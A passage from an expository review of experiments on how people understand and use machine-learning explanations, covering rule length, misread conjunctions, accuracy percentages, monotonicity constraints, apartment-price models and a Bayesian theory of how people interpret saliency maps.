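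People may also misunderstand "and" in a rule. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party means people who are either, but a rule with two conditions applies only to cases that meet both. The researchers repeated the experiment with entry questions designed to exclude people who misread the word. For cities, the preference for longer rules disappeared, with the correlation between preference and length falling from 0.20 to −0.03. For mushrooms, the correlation fell only from 0.37 to 0.28, so misreading can't be the whole explanation.

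With the entry questions, 31% of people failed the quiz for cities and 44% failed it for mushrooms, compared with 11% and 13% before. The second group was therefore more carefully selected, which may explain part of the change. The failures also suggest that many people misread rules written in short, ordinary words. Michalski wanted programs to state their results in ordinary language, but ordinary language doesn't always have the exact meaning a program gives it.

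In a third experiment, the researchers told people how often each rule about films had been right. One rule was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%, and another for 29 of 55, or 53%. The larger sample makes the 52% much more reliable. People tended to prefer rules with a higher percentage, but the number of films had no reliable effect on their choices. Percentages are familiar, but a front end that reports its accuracy as a simple percentage would still encourage people to overlook sample size.

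The 2018 paper reviews several earlier studies with conflicting results on whether people understand smaller models better. Huysmans and colleagues found that larger models made people slower, less accurate and less confident. Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students which of two models was easier to understand. The students preferred larger models on labour, a subject they were expected to know about, but smaller ones on contact lenses. Igor Kononenko found that medical experts rejected a program's rules as too short and preferred explanations that listed how every attribute counted for or against the diagnosis.

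Differences in what the researchers measured explain much of this disagreement. Short models tend to do better when researchers measure time and errors, while longer ones can do better when people rate how convincing or understandable a model is. The participants' knowledge matters too. A doctor who usually considers ten symptoms has reason to distrust a rule that mentions two, while a patient doesn't expect the rule to mention more. Condry's advice to use few attributes can conflict with his advice to present output in a familiar form, because the form experts know may be long.

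### Familiar terms and what users already know

Designers can build some of the users' knowledge into a model by training it with a monotonicity constraint, which fixes whether increasing a feature can raise or lower the prediction. In a program that screens for dementia, for example, a worse memory score could never count as evidence that a patient is healthy. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001), in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, generated rules with and without such constraints and asked experts how willing they would be to use them in practice. The answers measure acceptance, which is close to what Condry hoped to achieve, but they can't show that an expert understands a rule well enough to know when it will fail. Experts may accept a wrong rule because it agrees with what they were taught.

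Some people don't want explanations in familiar terms. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) reports people's comments on different kinds of explanation for automated decisions. Eight participants wanted more statistics and numbers, and two wanted professional information they could learn from, rather than well-known terms such as blood pressure. These comments come from a group of only 25 responses (3.5% of the total), so they are evidence that such users exist but not that they are common.

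The participants also disagreed about comparisons. Some wanted an explanation to deal only with their own case, because everyone's circumstances are different and the program might not take them all into account. Others wanted to be compared with similar people, or with people who had received the opposite decision. Condry's front end translates the output for "a non-expert user", but these non-experts differed in the explanations they wanted. A designer could let users choose the kind of explanation, although the preferences for 16 or 32 concepts are a reason to check that people can use what they choose.

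### Purpose and place in a process

Condry also wanted authors to say what a model is for. All the participants in the apartment experiments knew that their model estimated prices, and those who saw its formula knew which inputs it used. They still accepted prices that were far too high, so knowing a model's purpose is evidently not enough to catch its errors. Testing whether it helps at all would require a comparison with people who didn't know the purpose.

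The same experiments give some support to his advice about fitting a model into a process. In the third, 1,000 people estimated the price of every apartment before they knew they would see a model. They could then revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the formula were no worse than the others at correcting the model's error on the apartment with three bathrooms. The model and its formula had not changed, so people's use of a model can depend on when they see it. Hospitals could apply this by having radiologists record their opinion before they see a program's score.

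However, the third experiment changed both the order and the price that people saw when they made their final estimate. In the first two experiments, they saw their guess of the model's price, while in the third they saw their own first estimate. People who predicted the model well in the first two experiments had therefore been looking at a price that was too high. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that this contributed to the earlier result. A direct test of the effect of order would randomly assign people to see the model before or after making their own estimate.

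The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's price:

weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

Here *u*₁ is a person's first estimate, *u*₂ is the revised one and *m* is the model's price. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a model's price of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million has a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the visible two-feature model, the hidden eight-feature model, and the hidden model when the researchers described it as a "human expert". If the label changed how people interpreted the advice, the change was too small to affect their estimates.

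In a pilot for this experiment, people who could see the two-feature formula began to price new apartments as the model did, even before they saw its prices. They had apparently learned its rule from earlier examples. The risk is that people who learn from the model this way also learn to overvalue bathrooms, as the formula does.

Condry repeated a warning by Rüping that interpretability is hard to add to a finished model. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) gives some support for this. Sixty people used explanations to complete a task with two models, one of which the researchers had trained to be easier to explain. They needed 8.00 steps on average with that model and 11.45 with an ordinary one, and they found its explanations more useful. The task was also easier for a computer program with that model, so the advantage doesn't seem to depend on anything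 particular to human concepts.

### Predicting what people will conclude from an explanation

Designers would not need a new experiment for every design if they had a good theory of how people read explanations. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes a theory for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected a network's answer. The theory assumes that people at first expect the network to classify a picture as they would. On this account, they then compare the map with the maps they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and favour the answer whose map matches best.

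The theory combines these two steps with Bayes' rule:

*P*(*c* | map) ∝ *P*(*c*) × exp[−*λ*(1 − *s*)]

*P*(*c*) is the probability people give to answer *c* before they see the map, and *s* is the similarity between the network's map and people's own map for that answer. *λ* controls how quickly the map loses its influence as similarity falls. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people generalize less from one thing to another as the two become less similar. Medin and Schaffer's exemplar model has the same form, since each mismatch multiplies the similarity by the same factor.

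Suppose a picture shows a quill lying near a toaster, and people think there is a 70% chance that the network answered "toaster" and a 30% chance that it answered "quill". The network's map has a similarity of 0.2 to the map they would draw for "toaster" and 0.8 to the map they would draw for "quill". If *λ* is 3, the weight for "toaster" is 0.7 × 0.09, or about 0.06, and the weight for "quill" is 0.3 × 0.55, or about 0.16. The map therefore raises the probability of "quill" from 30% to 72%.

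Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, 59 of which the network had misclassified. One group of 41 people guessed which of two labels the network had chosen for each photograph, and another group of 46 did the same with the help of a map. The researchers built the human maps from the regions that other participants marked as important for each label.

Without a map, people expected the network to choose the correct label 73% of the time, although it had done so for only about a third of the photographs. This fits the assumption that people expect a network to see what they see, but it also fits a simpler belief that such programs are usually right. Maps raised the accuracy of people's predictions by about 14 percentage points for photographs the network had misclassified and lowered it slightly for the others.

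The theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's success on each photograph. This is a close fit for a theory with one adjustable number, but Yang and colleagues didn't plan this test in advance. The theory also starts from people's answers about the same photographs without a map, so part of the fit comes from knowing which photographs people find easy. Changing parts of the theory showed the psychology's contribution more clearly. Predictions got significantly worse when the researchers ignored the maps, compared them pixel by pixel, or replaced the exponential with a curve that did not fall steadily as similarity decreased.

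These maps helped people anticipate a network's mistakes, whereas the formulas in the apartment experiments made people worse at correcting a model's error. The tasks were quite different. People could see what was in a photograph, and each map was specific to that photograph, so a highlight in an odd place was a sign that something had gone wrong. In the apartment experiments, people didn't know the true price, and the formula was the same for every apartment, so it didn't draw attention to the unusual one.

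For 33 of the 89 photographs, the map made people's predictions of the network worse. A designer could use the theory to find such maps and withhold them. But the theory requires drawings from people for every picture and every possible answer, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge limits its use. It also covers only pictures so far. To apply it to a loan decision, someone would first have to learn which reasons people would give for each decision and how similar those reasons seem to them.
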